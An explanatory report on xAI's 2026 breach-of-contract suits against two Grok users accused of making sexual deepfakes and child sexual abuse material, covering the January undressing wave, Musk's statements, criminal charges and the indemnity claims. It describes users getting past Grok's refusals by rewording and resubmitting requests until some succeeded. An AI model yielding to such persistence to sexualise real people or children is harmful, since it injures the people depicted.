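# xAI's lawsuits against Grok users over AI-generated child sexual abuse material

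## What is Grok, and what happened with its image tools before the lawsuit?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, that also makes and edits pictures and short videos. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. It alleges that he got past the chatbot's protections to make sexual images of real adults and children, and that this broke the contract every user accepts. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Reuters, 2026) called the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material. In August xAI sued a second man. People who say Grok users made such images of them are suing xAI, which wants the two men to bear the cost of such lawsuits. No court had tested the allegations against either man when the press reported the suits.

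Both sides rely on events from the year before the lawsuit. In that year, xAI gave Grok new image tools, users made images of real people with them, and Musk said publicly who he thought was to blame.

### The company, the chatbot and the social network

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and released Grok that November. The second version added image generation in August 2024. Users can reach Grok through its own app or website, where results stay private unless the user shares them. X, formerly Twitter, also has a Grok tab and a public Grok account. Anyone on X can tag that account under someone else's post with a request, and Grok's reply, including any image, is public. Most of the trouble in January 2026 involved this public account. The restrictions that followed varied depending on how users accessed Grok.

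xAI, which makes Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion*. By early 2026 the parent company, XAI Holdings, had billions of dollars in debt, Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, was acquiring xAI, including X. Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, linked the deal to plans for data centres in space. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company, and in June SpaceX raised 75 billion dollars in its first public sale of shares, according to 杨 (2026), in *xAI 正式更名为 SpaceXAI，全新 logo 同步上路*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

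The company also announced that its name was now SpaceXAI, which *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported on 7 July, one week before the suit against Harwood. On 4 October, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, because President Trump had called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Some court filings therefore use the name SpaceXAI for the same company that most press coverage of the lawsuits calls xAI.

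### What the terms mean, and how a report reaches police

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images or videos of minors, including those made or altered with AI. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing something they did not do. These categories can overlap. A sexual deepfake is NCII if it shows an adult who never agreed to it, and CSAM if it shows a child, regardless of consent. Many of the January pictures were harder to classify because they put adults into swimwear or underwear without showing them naked, and whether that is illegal depends on the country.

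Safeguards are the filters, refusals and account checks meant to stop Grok from producing forbidden content. A filter can reject a request before an image is generated, or block the finished image after checking it. Account checks apply to the user, for example by keeping out someone the company has already banned.

When a US company finds apparent CSAM on its service, it normally reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national CyberTipline, rather than to local police. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, but not to search for it. NCMEC's staff work out where the suspect or child seems to be and pass the report to police there, who can then ask the company for more information. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026) describes a lawsuit against xAI whose plaintiffs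 allege that, after one such report, investigators asked the company for the generated images and for IP address data that could identify the user. A report's usefulness to police therefore depends largely on the files and account details that come with it. xAI says it sent NCMEC 73,604 reports in 2026, a figure from the Harwood complaint cited in PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

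### "Spicy Mode", August 2025

By April 2025 at the latest, well before the scandal broke, X's phone app let users press and hold a picture in someone else's post and have Grok edit it, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). In May, an investigative report showed that the public Grok account was answering requests to undress people in photographs and posting the results. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* mentioned this episode when the same thing happened again months later.

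On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool for generating images and videos. Users could animate a Grok-generated picture in one of four modes, including "Spicy". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted that an xAI employee had written, in a post since deleted, that this mode "can do nudity". Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) reported that the tool went first to paying subscribers with iPhones and that Musk showed it off on X. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* described the output at launch as sexualised content and partial nudity. xAI had built and advertised an adult feature, which complicates any later argument that users who got sexual images out of Grok were working against the product's purpose. However, a company may permit fictional adult nudity and still forbid sexual images of children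 and of real people.

Within weeks, fourteen consumer and privacy organisations, including the Consumer Federation of America and EPIC (2025), asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate xAI over non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They conceded that Grok did not at that time offer "Spicy", its sexual video mode, for photographs that users uploaded, but objected that the tool could still produce nude imagery resembling particular people.

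### The edit button and the wave of images

In late December 2025, X added a button to pictures in posts that let users open them in Grok's image editor with one click, no matter who had posted them. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that nobody could opt out. Some users advised each other to upload pictures as GIFs, an animation format that lowered the quality but did not show the button. Nightshade and Glaze, two programs artists use to spoil their pictures as AI training data, did not prevent this kind of editing.

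Sources disagree about the day the feature launched, but the evidence favours 24 December or earlier. PetaPixel reproduced users' complaints about it from 24 and 25 December, and Roboin described the button on X's website on the 26th. The Independent and Deepfake Watch give 29 December, possibly because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate, later used that day as the start of the period for its count of Grok's images.

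Musk joined in on 31 December, sharing a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's body. (Roboin dates the bikini picture to 1 January, probably because of time zones.) He also reposted a bikini edit of Bill Gates, according to Deepfake Watch. On 2 January he wrote that he could not stop laughing at a Grok image of a toaster in a bikini.

Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, according to analytics company data reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many of the requests were to undress women or children in real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about three million of the images over eleven days were sexualised. Researcher Genevieve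 Oh watched the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, Bloomberg reported on 7 January in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

It is hard to tell from the counts how much of this Musk caused. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to his posts, and the timing fits. But by then the button was about a week old, people were already using it on strangers' photographs, and a trend like this draws in more people once the results are public. His posts certainly gave the bikini edits a far larger audience and presented them as a joke.

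### Musk's warning, and the limits of January 2026

The first apparent admission was a post by the chatbot on the Grok account, which referred to "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing. News agencies and *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the post. It is weak evidence of what the company knew or intended, because the chatbot generated the text.

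On Saturday 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He added "We're not kidding" in a second post that day. International Business Times UK's *'Not Kidding' : Elon Musk Warns Twitter Users on Misusing AI* reproduced both posts. Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will...: Musk on vulgar content* (2026) reported that the first was a reply to a post defending Grok against talk of "inappropriate images", and that it came one day after India's IT ministry had ordered X to take down unlawful content.

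X's official safety account repeated the statement that day and extended it to anyone "prompting" Grok for such content. It said X removes illegal material, including CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts involved and works with the police where necessary. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response included no apology and no changes to Grok. xAI answered journalists' requests for comment with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", but X did not deny that the images existed (Fortune, 2026). X's new terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January, explicitly made users responsible for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

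The warning in effect treats a person who types a request to Grok like a person who uploads a finished file. That comparison is contestable, because xAI's software creates the picture from the user's request and, often, somebody else's photograph.

Conger and colleagues date the first restriction on the tool to 8 January, while The Independent dates it to 9 January. The Grok account on X began making images only for paying subscribers, and output fell sharply. Non-paying users could still make such edits through the button on X and through Grok's own app and website, so the limit reduced the flow of public images more than it restricted access to the tool.

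On Wednesday 14 January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and added, "Literally zero." Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* reported that he said Grok would refuse illegal requests and had to obey the law of each country or state. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company would fix the bug at once if that happened.

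Musk's statement covered only naked images that he knew of. Most of the public complaint was about sexualised pictures, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so its estimates for children do not support his statement, but do not by themselves disprove it either. His remark about hacking matters more for what came later, because he was already blaming users who trick the system.

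That evening X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the ban also covered paying subscribers, and Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reported that X added blocks that varied by country. Gizmodo found the announcement confusing because it set different rules for people who tagged the Grok account and people who opened the Grok tab. A week later Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikini pictures, while the separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. By 19 March xAI had limited Imagine to paying subscribers on the app and website as well.

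By then regulators in several countries had opened investigations, and a group of teenagers had sued xAI in California. Harwood had faced criminal charges in South Carolina since his arrest in February. xAI's 12-page complaint against him opens with a screenshot of Musk's 3 January warning, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

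## What does xAI accuse Terry Harwood of, and what does it want from the court?

xAI is suing Harwood, who is 67, for breach of contract, over sexual images that he allegedly made from ordinary photographs of real people. It wants damages, a court order keeping him off Grok for good, and payment of its legal costs if the people he allegedly pictured sue it. South Carolina has separately charged him with crimes involving CSAM. The criminal charges and xAI's allegations overlap, but it is unclear by how much.

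### What xAI says Harwood did

xAI dates the uploads from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026 and says they went through two accounts, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Harwood allegedly opened the accounts under "false identities", a phrase from the complaint that appears in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI says he then asked Grok either to alter the photographs or to make new sexual images and videos of the people in them, who neither knew nor consented.

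xAI says Grok refused Harwood's requests on "numerous occasions" because they broke its moderation rules. Harwood allegedly changed them and tried again, and some got through. xAI calls these "misleading prompts", though the method it describes is mostly persistence. Tech Brew saw no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok, and by xAI's account he typed requests into the product as any other user would. In 2024, by contrast, Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys to an image generator.

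Press reports differ on whether xAI alleges that Harwood produced sexual images of children. Reuters wrote that he allegedly "tried" to make explicit deepfakes from photographs of adults and minors and that he created sexual imagery of adults, which could be read to mean that he succeeded only with adults. The complaint goes further in the passages that Mike Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), where xAI alleges that Harwood "manipulated Grok to create CSAM" and that he generated and distributed both CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

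That is awkward for xAI to put in a court filing after Musk's "literally zero" post of 14 January. The two do not strictly conflict, because the quoted passages give no date for the first alleged image of a child. But if the complaint is right, Harwood had been uploading photographs for five weeks by then.

Harwood allegedly began on 8 December, before X's edit button and Musk's bikini posts appeared. This helps xAI, because he could not have got the idea from them. But "Spicy" mode was available by then, so xAI was advertising sexual content when he allegedly started.

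The end date is less helpful, because the alleged uploads continued for five weeks after X announced its new blocks on 14 January. Harwood allegedly used xAI accounts, which suggests he worked in Grok's own app or website, the part of the product xAI had restricted least.

Press accounts of the complaint also leave out when xAI closed his accounts. The company may have shut him out on 18 February, the day of his last upload, or he may have stopped on his own. Every refusal gave xAI a sign that something was wrong, so it matters whether the company acted within days of the first refusals or left the accounts open through ten weeks of attempts.

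xAI's explanation for all this is that Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control", a description that Tech Brew quotes from the complaint. On this view a person who makes an illegal picture with Grok is its only author, much as a person who writes a threatening letter is the only author of the letter, whoever made the pen. The trouble is that a pen does not turn down requests. xAI decides what Grok will refuse, and the refusals are a central part of its story about Harwood. When an altered request gets through, it does so because xAI's own filter let it through.

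The Next Web describes xAI's position more carefully. By its account, xAI does not deny that Grok can produce such material, only that it did so willingly, and blames the user for wearing down the safeguards. This position is easier to defend than neutrality, but by taking it xAI concedes that a persistent amateur could get past the safeguards. Tech Brew found it unclear what exactly those safeguards were.

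### The criminal charges

The criminal case began before xAI's lawsuit, with a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The report led investigators from a state task force on internet crimes against children to Harwood, and they arrested him on 26 February 2026, eight days after the last alleged upload. The South Carolina Attorney General announced the arrest on 9 March, along with those of three other men in unrelated cases, in *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026).

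Harwood faces three felony counts of second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor and five of third-degree. In South Carolina, the second-degree offence covers making, copying and distributing sexual material that shows a minor, and the third-degree offence covers possessing it. Each of the eight counts carries up to ten years in prison, so the theoretical maximum is 80 years, although judges can let sentences run at the same time.

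Investigators allege that he possessed and distributed files. PetaPixel reported that police arrested him for creating explicit images of minors, but the investigators' announcement does not say this. It also does not mention Grok, xAI or artificial intelligence, or name the company whose report reached NCMEC. xAI may have sent the report, since it reports users to the centre, but it could also have come from another service where someone shared the files.

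The only public link between the charges and Grok comes from xAI, whose complaint says that "at least some" of the images in the criminal case "were generated or altered" with Grok, according to The Verge's *xAI sues a man for using Grok to generate CSAM ‘deepfakes’*. There is good reason to take this seriously, since xAI should be able to recognise what its own system made, and a company does not lightly admit that its product generated CSAM. But "at least some" could mean two files or nearly all of them, and the quoted words do not connect any image to a particular count, so it is unclear how much of the state's case depends on Grok images.

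The answer affects how much the criminal case can help xAI. A conviction for files that came from elsewhere would prove nothing about his use of Grok. If he were convicted over images made with Grok, that would help xAI a lot, because a civil court may treat facts that a jury has found beyond reasonable doubt as settled. An acquittal would not end xAI's lawsuit, since the company only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. None of the announced charges concerns the alleged images of adults, so xAI would have to prove that part of its case without the state's help.

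The Attorney General stressed that the law presumes all four men innocent unless a court finds them guilty. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report a plea, trial date or verdict in Harwood's case.

### The rules he allegedly broke

xAI bases its lawsuit on its terms of service and the Acceptable Use Policy that goes with them. The complaint quotes four prohibitions, which Techdirt reproduces. Users may not:

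- use Grok in a way that violates someone's privacy or right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name and likeness;
- undress or "nudify" real people, or otherwise alter a real person's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context;
- show the likenesses of people in a pornographic manner;
- sexualise or exploit children.

Any sexual image of a real child would break the last rule and probably the other three. For images of adults, xAI relies on the first three. In its list of alleged breaches, xAI cites the privacy and publicity rule for sexual images of people who had not consented, and the rule on children for CSAM.

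None of these four rules depends on how the user got the image, so xAI can show a breach without proving its allegations about refusals and false names. They do make the alleged breach look deliberate, and they give xAI an answer to the charge that Grok was built to produce such images. They also support its request for a permanent ban, because a man who allegedly used false identities could do so again.

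The rules also apply whether or not the user committed a crime. Masnick objects in Techdirt that the same argument would let xAI sue a user for breaking any of its terms, including ones that forbid lawful behaviour. His criticism carries some weight because he has long held a view close to xAI's, that users rather than platforms should answer for what users do. He still found it strange for a company to sue someone for using a tool in a way the company had made possible. He also notes that the complaint leaves out how xAI built and promoted the feature.

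He is right in principle about how far the argument extends, but xAI would find it hard to sue over trivial breaches because courts award little for a breach of contract that caused no loss.

### What xAI has to prove

To win a claim for breach of contract in Texas, xAI must show that it had a valid contract with Harwood, that it did what the contract required of it, that Harwood broke the contract, and that the breach caused xAI loss.

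xAI should be able to establish fairly easily that a contract existed. People who click to accept a website's terms are usually bound by them, whether or not they read them, and using a false name does not normally change that. But xAI must also connect the two accounts to Harwood, which a false name makes harder. It could perhaps do so through internet addresses, payment details, devices or the uploaded photographs. The police investigation may have produced such evidence, although prosecutors don't have to share it with a private company.

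xAI's own performance is also simple on its face, since it supplied the service. For the breach it can use its records. The exact dates in the complaint, and the account of refusals followed by altered requests, suggest that the company kept a detailed log of what went into the accounts. Whether it kept every image that came out matters more, because an upload and a refused request would show what Harwood wanted but not that Grok produced it. The terms may well forbid attempts too, but xAI alleges finished images.

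Loss is the hardest part of the claim to prove. xAI says that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". Legal risk becomes a loss only when somebody sues and the company has to pay for lawyers, a settlement or a judgment. Reputational damage can be a loss, but courts want reasonable certainty about its amount and cause. The cause is hard to prove here because the wave of public images in January had already damaged Grok's reputation, while results from xAI accounts like the two Harwood allegedly used are private by default.

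The state's announcement in March did not connect Harwood with Grok, and as far as public reports show, nobody else did until xAI sued him in July. It is hard to see how his alleged conduct could have hurt Grok's reputation before the public knew Grok was involved. xAI could answer that investigators knew, or that the people who received the images did. It could also claim what it spent investigating the accounts and dealing with the police, which would be a smaller sum but much easier to prove. News reports of the complaint mention no such figure.

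Harwood could also argue that xAI failed to limit its losses, since contract law expects an injured party to take reasonable steps to do so. If xAI's system repeatedly flagged his requests and the company left the accounts open, he could say that it should not recover for harm it might have prevented. That defence depends on when the accounts were closed, and that date is missing. xAI would reply by pointing to his alleged use of false identities to stay unnoticed.

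### Damages and a declaration

xAI has not put a figure on the damages it wants. It will probably have to do so at some point. A federal court can normally hear a contract dispute between private parties only if they are citizens of different states and more than 75,000 dollars is at stake. The value of the other remedies may count towards that sum, so xAI does not necessarily need 75,000 dollars of proven losses to stay in federal court. It does need them, or some other provable amount, to collect money.

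Maruf reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that the company also wants a declaration that Harwood broke its terms. A declaration is a formal ruling on the parties' legal rights and obligations that awards no money. It could be more useful to xAI than damages, because xAI could cite the finding against Harwood if one of the people in the alleged images later sued, and would not have to prove how much its reputation had suffered.

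### A permanent ban

xAI wants an injunction that would permanently stop Harwood from opening an xAI account or using Grok. At first sight this is a strange thing to ask a judge for. xAI runs the service, it can close any account, and by its own count it suspended more than 52,000 in the first part of 2026 without going to court.

An injunction would have two advantages over closing Harwood's account. First, it would apply to Harwood whatever account he used. Closing an account blocks only a name and perhaps an email address or a bank card, which is of limited use against someone who allegedly invented identities. Depending on its wording, the injunction might also cover other companies' apps that run on xAI's models, where xAI has no account of his to close. Second, if he came back, the judge could hold him in contempt and fine or jail him, whereas after an ordinary suspension xAI could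 only suspend him or sue him again.

The court-ordered ban would work mostly through fear of the penalty, since it would not help xAI detect a new account under a new false name. Harwood already faces up to ten years on each of eight felony counts, so the threat of a contempt order would probably add little deterrence. A prison sentence, or release conditions that limit his internet use, could make the ban irrelevant for years. The ban also would not stop him from using other companies' image generators.

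An injunction is not automatic even if a plaintiff wins. A federal judge must find that money could not repair the harm, that the order is fair to both sides and that it serves the public interest. xAI can easily argue that a ban would serve the public interest and that it would be fair, since Harwood has no obvious need for Grok. He could object that nobody has accused him of using it since February and that the criminal case already restrains him. If he does not contest the ban, xAI will probably get it, and it may be the easiest remedy for the company to win.

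### Payment of xAI's legal costs

The request that has drawn most attention is that Harwood pay xAI's "reasonable expenses incurred defending itself" if a victim of his alleged conduct sues the company, according to the complaint as quoted by PetaPixel. xAI relies on the indemnification clause in its terms of service, in which users agree to cover certain losses and costs of the company. Whether a court would enforce such a clause against an individual user is contested.

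The quoted request covers only the cost of defending a case, mainly lawyers' bills, while the clause also covers damages and other liabilities. The request has no upper limit or end date, so xAI is asking for a promise about lawsuits that may come years from now, whose number and cost nobody can know in advance.

If one person sued xAI over images that Harwood allegedly made of them, the sum would at least be simple to work out. It would be much harder in a class action, where many people sue together over images that many users made, because xAI would have to show how much of its legal bill came from Harwood's alleged images. A fair share could be tiny, since most of the work would go into arguing about how xAI designed and sold Grok, which the company would have to do even if he had never opened an account.

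The reported remedies would all go to xAI. None would pay or notify the people in the photographs, or require Harwood to hand over or delete the alleged images. That is normal for a contract lawsuit, because the people in the photographs are not parties to the contract. They would have to bring their own claims against Harwood, xAI or both. A ruling that Harwood must cover xAI's costs would not stop them from suing the company, but xAI could then try to recover part of the expense from him, and he may be unable to pay.

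### The court and the state of the case

The lawsuit is in the Wichita Falls division of the Northern District of Texas, a federal court more than 900 miles from Harwood's part of South Carolina. Techdirt reported that it went immediately to Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Masnick calls Musk's favourite judge. That is a critic's label and does not show that the judge favours Musk. O'Connor also presides over a contract suit that xAI brought against a woman who had sued it in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

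Harwood has not publicly given his side. Reuters could not immediately find contact details for him, and Maruf asked Harwood's lawyer in the criminal case for comment. Two days after the filing, The Next Web wrote that Harwood had not publicly responded to it. xAI's spokespeople did not immediately respond to Reuters, so xAI's position comes almost entirely from the complaint.

Federal rules gave xAI 90 days, until mid-October, to formally deliver the lawsuit to Harwood. He then had 21 days to answer, or longer if he agreed to skip formal delivery. Unless the judge extended the deadlines or paused the case, the court record should show an answer, or his failure to give one, by about early December 2026. Press coverage up to then does not appear to report formal delivery, an answer, a default or any ruling.

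Answering xAI's lawsuit is risky for Harwood because prosecutors in South Carolina could use anything he says in the Texas case against him. A defence lawyer would normally tell him to say as little as possible. He can refuse to answer questions in both cases, but only the civil court may hold his silence against him. He could ask Judge O'Connor to pause xAI's lawsuit until the criminal case is over, and judges often agree when the two cases cover the same events. He would have to hire a lawyer or make the request himself, because the state must provide a lawyer for a defendant who cannot afford one in a felony case but not in a contract dispute.

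If Harwood doesn't respond to the lawsuit, xAI can ask for a default judgment. The court would treat the company's factual allegations as admitted, except for the amount of damages, and decide whether those facts justify what xAI wants. xAI could win the declaration and the ban without anyone challenging its description of Grok as a neutral tool or asking when it first noticed the accounts.

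## Why did xAI sue a second Grok user in August 2026?

xAI sued Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, for allegedly using Grok to turn photographs of children into CSAM, which its terms of service forbid. Cost was probably a large part of the reason. A family whose daughter he had photographed sued xAI in July, and by mid-August the same law firm had filed four such suits. xAI wants Bloodworth to pay for its defence against his alleged victims. He has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

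The suit became news in August, but xAI seems to have filed it in July. Politico reported that xAI filed it in late July, about two weeks after suing Harwood, according to a Russian news agency's summary, ПРАЙМ's *xAI требует от пользователей Grok оплатить судебные расходы, пишет Politico* (2026). This suggests a date around 28 July. The suit had appeared in incident databases by 21 August, the date of an AI-generated entry, OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). A gap of a few weeks is not surprising, because plaintiffs don't have to announce their lawsuits.

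### The criminal case

Bloodworth, 43, was known locally for photographing families and children. On 8 June 2026 Bentonville police received a tip that someone was generating CSAM with Grok. They linked the account to Bloodworth, searched his home two days later and arrested him, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Arrested for Generating CSAM Using AI*, a summary of news reports. He was at first accused of 100 counts of possessing CSAM and one drug offence. The authorities asked his clients to come forward if they suspected someone had misused their photographs.

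By late July Bloodworth faced more than 200 counts, some for allegedly creating deepfakes, which a new Arkansas law forbids. Police say they found more than 1,700 images and videos on his phone, many apparently altered with Grok. These details come from ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026), which draws on the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette and the television station KATV. He pleaded not guilty on 20 July and was free on bond under strict conditions while awaiting trial.

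The deepfake charges could help xAI more than the possession charges, because prosecutors must show that Bloodworth made the images, not just that he had them. The link to Grok is also better supported than in Harwood's case, where the only public basis for it is xAI's own claim. The Arkansas investigation began with a tip about Grok. News reports do not say who sent it, though xAI is an obvious candidate.

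The alleged misuse may have begun well before the tip. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the incident to 22 April 2026, citing the first family's complaint. X had announced its blocks on sexualised edits of real people three months before that date, and xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers a month before it. If the date is right, neither measure prevented the alleged images, and police in Bentonville did not hear about them for almost seven weeks.

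That would make Bloodworth a more awkward defendant for xAI than Harwood, because the company had been warned by April, whereas Harwood's alleged uploads began before the January scandal. But an account that could use Imagine in April was probably paid, so xAI may have billing records that tie it to Bloodworth.

### The families' suits

The first family's suit concerns Bloodworth's alleged images. Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the family, said the suit arose from the criminal investigation of a Bentonville photographer. The suit alleges that someone used real photographs of the child to generate the images. The AI Incident Database identifies that person as Bloodworth and quotes a KATV report that he allegedly did the same with pictures of other clients.

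The events followed each other quickly:

- **10 June:** Police arrest Bloodworth.
- **14 July:** xAI sues Harwood in Texas.
- **16 July:** Potts Law Firm announces that it is investigating possible claims for families affected by the Bentonville case.
- **20 July:** Bloodworth pleads not guilty.
- **23 July:** The firm announces the first family's suit against xAI.
- **Late July:** xAI sues Bloodworth.
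- **30 July:** The firm announces a second family's suit.
- **14 August:** The firm announces a fourth.

The first family sued two xAI companies and X Corp., which runs the social network, in federal court in Little Rock (case number 4:26-CV-750). The family wants damages for emotional distress and violations of privacy, among other harms. It did not name Bloodworth as a defendant, so xAI has to pursue him itself if it wants him to share the cost.

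It is less certain that all four suits involve him. The AI Incident Database files the second under the same incident as the first. The fourth (5:26-cv-5204) is in the Western District of Arkansas, which includes Bentonville, and is Potts Law Firm's first on behalf of a boy. The firm did not mention Bloodworth when it announced that suit, though it said more families had come forward after its earlier suits. A connection is likely, but xAI would have to establish that he made the images in that case before making him pay for it.

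### Why victims sued in one case and not the other

When xAI sued Harwood, no victim was known to have sued the company over his alleged images. One reason may be that South Carolina's announcement of his arrest did not mention Grok, so the people in the images had no public way of learning that it was involved.

Bloodworth's clients were much easier to reach. Parents knew who had photographed their children, the authorities asked them to get in touch, and news reports named Grok within days of the arrest. In a notice dated 16 July, a law firm looking for families with possible claims referred to "thousands" of AI-generated images. Police reported about 1,700 files and did not say that all of them were AI-made. The police figure is safer to use because the law firm was seeking clients.

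The timing suggests that the first family's suit may have caused xAI's, but does not prove it. xAI waited about four and a half months after Harwood's arrest to sue him but only about seven weeks after Bloodworth's, and it apparently sued Bloodworth within days of the family's announcement.

But xAI had already sued Harwood, and no victim's suit is known to have prompted that. It could quickly adapt the Harwood complaint for another defendant. It could also have seen from the notice of 16 July that suits were coming. The families probably led xAI to sue sooner, but it might have sued anyway.

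xAI also contends that Bloodworth is responsible for the material, according to Schonauer (2026) in *Social News*, citing PetaPixel's coverage. gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) describes the suit as a public argument that the user is liable and the toolmaker is not, and as a possible sign of a trend towards "preemptive litigation against bad actors". "Preemptive" fits Harwood's case better than Bloodworth's, since the first Arkansas family had probably already sued when xAI filed against Bloodworth.

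By contrast, Derek Potts, who leads the families' law firm, said in the August announcement, "Our focus remains on the conduct and actions of the companies" whose technology was involved. A court could find both that Bloodworth broke xAI's rules, as alleged, and that xAI was careless in how it built or guarded Grok.

### What xAI wants from Bloodworth

According to ПРАЙМ, Politico called xAI's approach unusual and aggressive, and noted that companies very rarely sue their own users for breaking their terms, even over alleged crimes. xAI wants both men to cover all its reasonable expenses in defending itself against claims by their alleged victims. ПРАЙМ lists reputational damage among those expenses, but it has probably combined separate demands, since reputational damage is not an expense of defending a lawsuit and xAI describes legal risk and reputational damage in Harwood's case as two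 harms it suffered.

LiFO's *Η xAI του Μασκ μηνύει δικούς της χρήστες* (2026), a Greek report, describes the same demand more broadly, as xAI wanting the two men to pay the costs of court cases against the company. Read literally, that could include suits over images unrelated to either man. The narrower version is more credible because it matches the wording of the Harwood complaint, which concerns lawsuits by victims of Harwood's own alleged conduct.

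Reports also differ on which contract xAI is relying on. ПРАЙМ refers to the terms of X, while OECD refers to xAI's terms of service. X and xAI have separate terms, so the difference could affect what Bloodworth agreed to pay. xAI's terms are probably the ones at issue, because the Harwood suit rests on them and Politico described the two suits as similar.

xAI's request is stronger against Bloodworth than it was against Harwood because real lawsuits now exist. It asked Harwood for a promise about cases that nobody was known to have brought, and judges are reluctant to rule on costs that may never arise. Now it can point to at least one filed case with legal fees to pay. Those costs are also easier to attribute to Bloodworth than a share of a class action's costs would be, because the first family's suit is about images that one man allegedly made.

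xAI's claim of harm to its reputation is also somewhat stronger. News reports had linked Grok to Bloodworth's alleged crimes for weeks before xAI sued him, so the company can show bad publicity that its own lawsuit did not cause. However, the January scandal still makes the harm hard to measure.

The suit could hurt xAI in the families' cases. To show that Bloodworth broke the contract as it alleges, xAI has to argue that Grok produced CSAM from photographs of children. The families need to prove much the same thing, and a company's statements in one lawsuit can usually be used as evidence against it in another. xAI may not be giving up much, because the police account already indicates that Grok made the images and the families could demand xAI's records. But after arguing in this suit that Grok made the images, xAI would find it hard to claim in the families' cases that their source is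 uncertain.

xAI also had another way to pursue him. Federal rules let a defendant ask to bring a third person into a case if that person may owe it some or all of what it has to pay. xAI could try this in the families' suits. By suing separately it gets to choose the court, subject to the usual limits, and can argue about the contract without the families taking part.

xAI may collect little even if it wins. Defending several federal lawsuits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Bloodworth is a local photographer facing more than 200 criminal counts. If he has business insurance, such policies usually exclude deliberate crimes. Any money xAI got from him would also leave less for the families if they sued him too.

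### The two suits compared

xAI had sued two users over alleged CSAM by the time of Politico's report in late August 2026. The press had by then described Harwood's case in far more detail.

| | Terry Harwood | Russell Bloodworth |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | South Carolina man, 67 | Arkansas photographer, 43 |
| Criminal case | Arrested 26 February 2026; eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor | Arrested 10 June 2026; more than 200 counts; pleaded not guilty on 20 July |
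| Date of xAI's suit | 14 July 2026 | Late July 2026, according to Politico |
| Court | Northern District of Texas, Wichita Falls | Not named in press reports |
| Claim | Breach of xAI's terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy | Breach of terms of service |
| Money sought | Damages and the cost of defending suits by alleged victims; no total given | Cost of defending suits by alleged victims, and reputational damage; no total reported |
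| Other remedies | Declaration and permanent ban from Grok | None reported |
| Alleged victims' suits against xAI | None known when xAI filed | First announced 23 July; four from the same law firm by 14 August, though not all clearly linked to him |
| Status of xAI's suit | No answer or ruling reported by early December 2026 | Pending in late August 2026 |

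## Can xAI's terms of service make a user pay for lawsuits against xAI?

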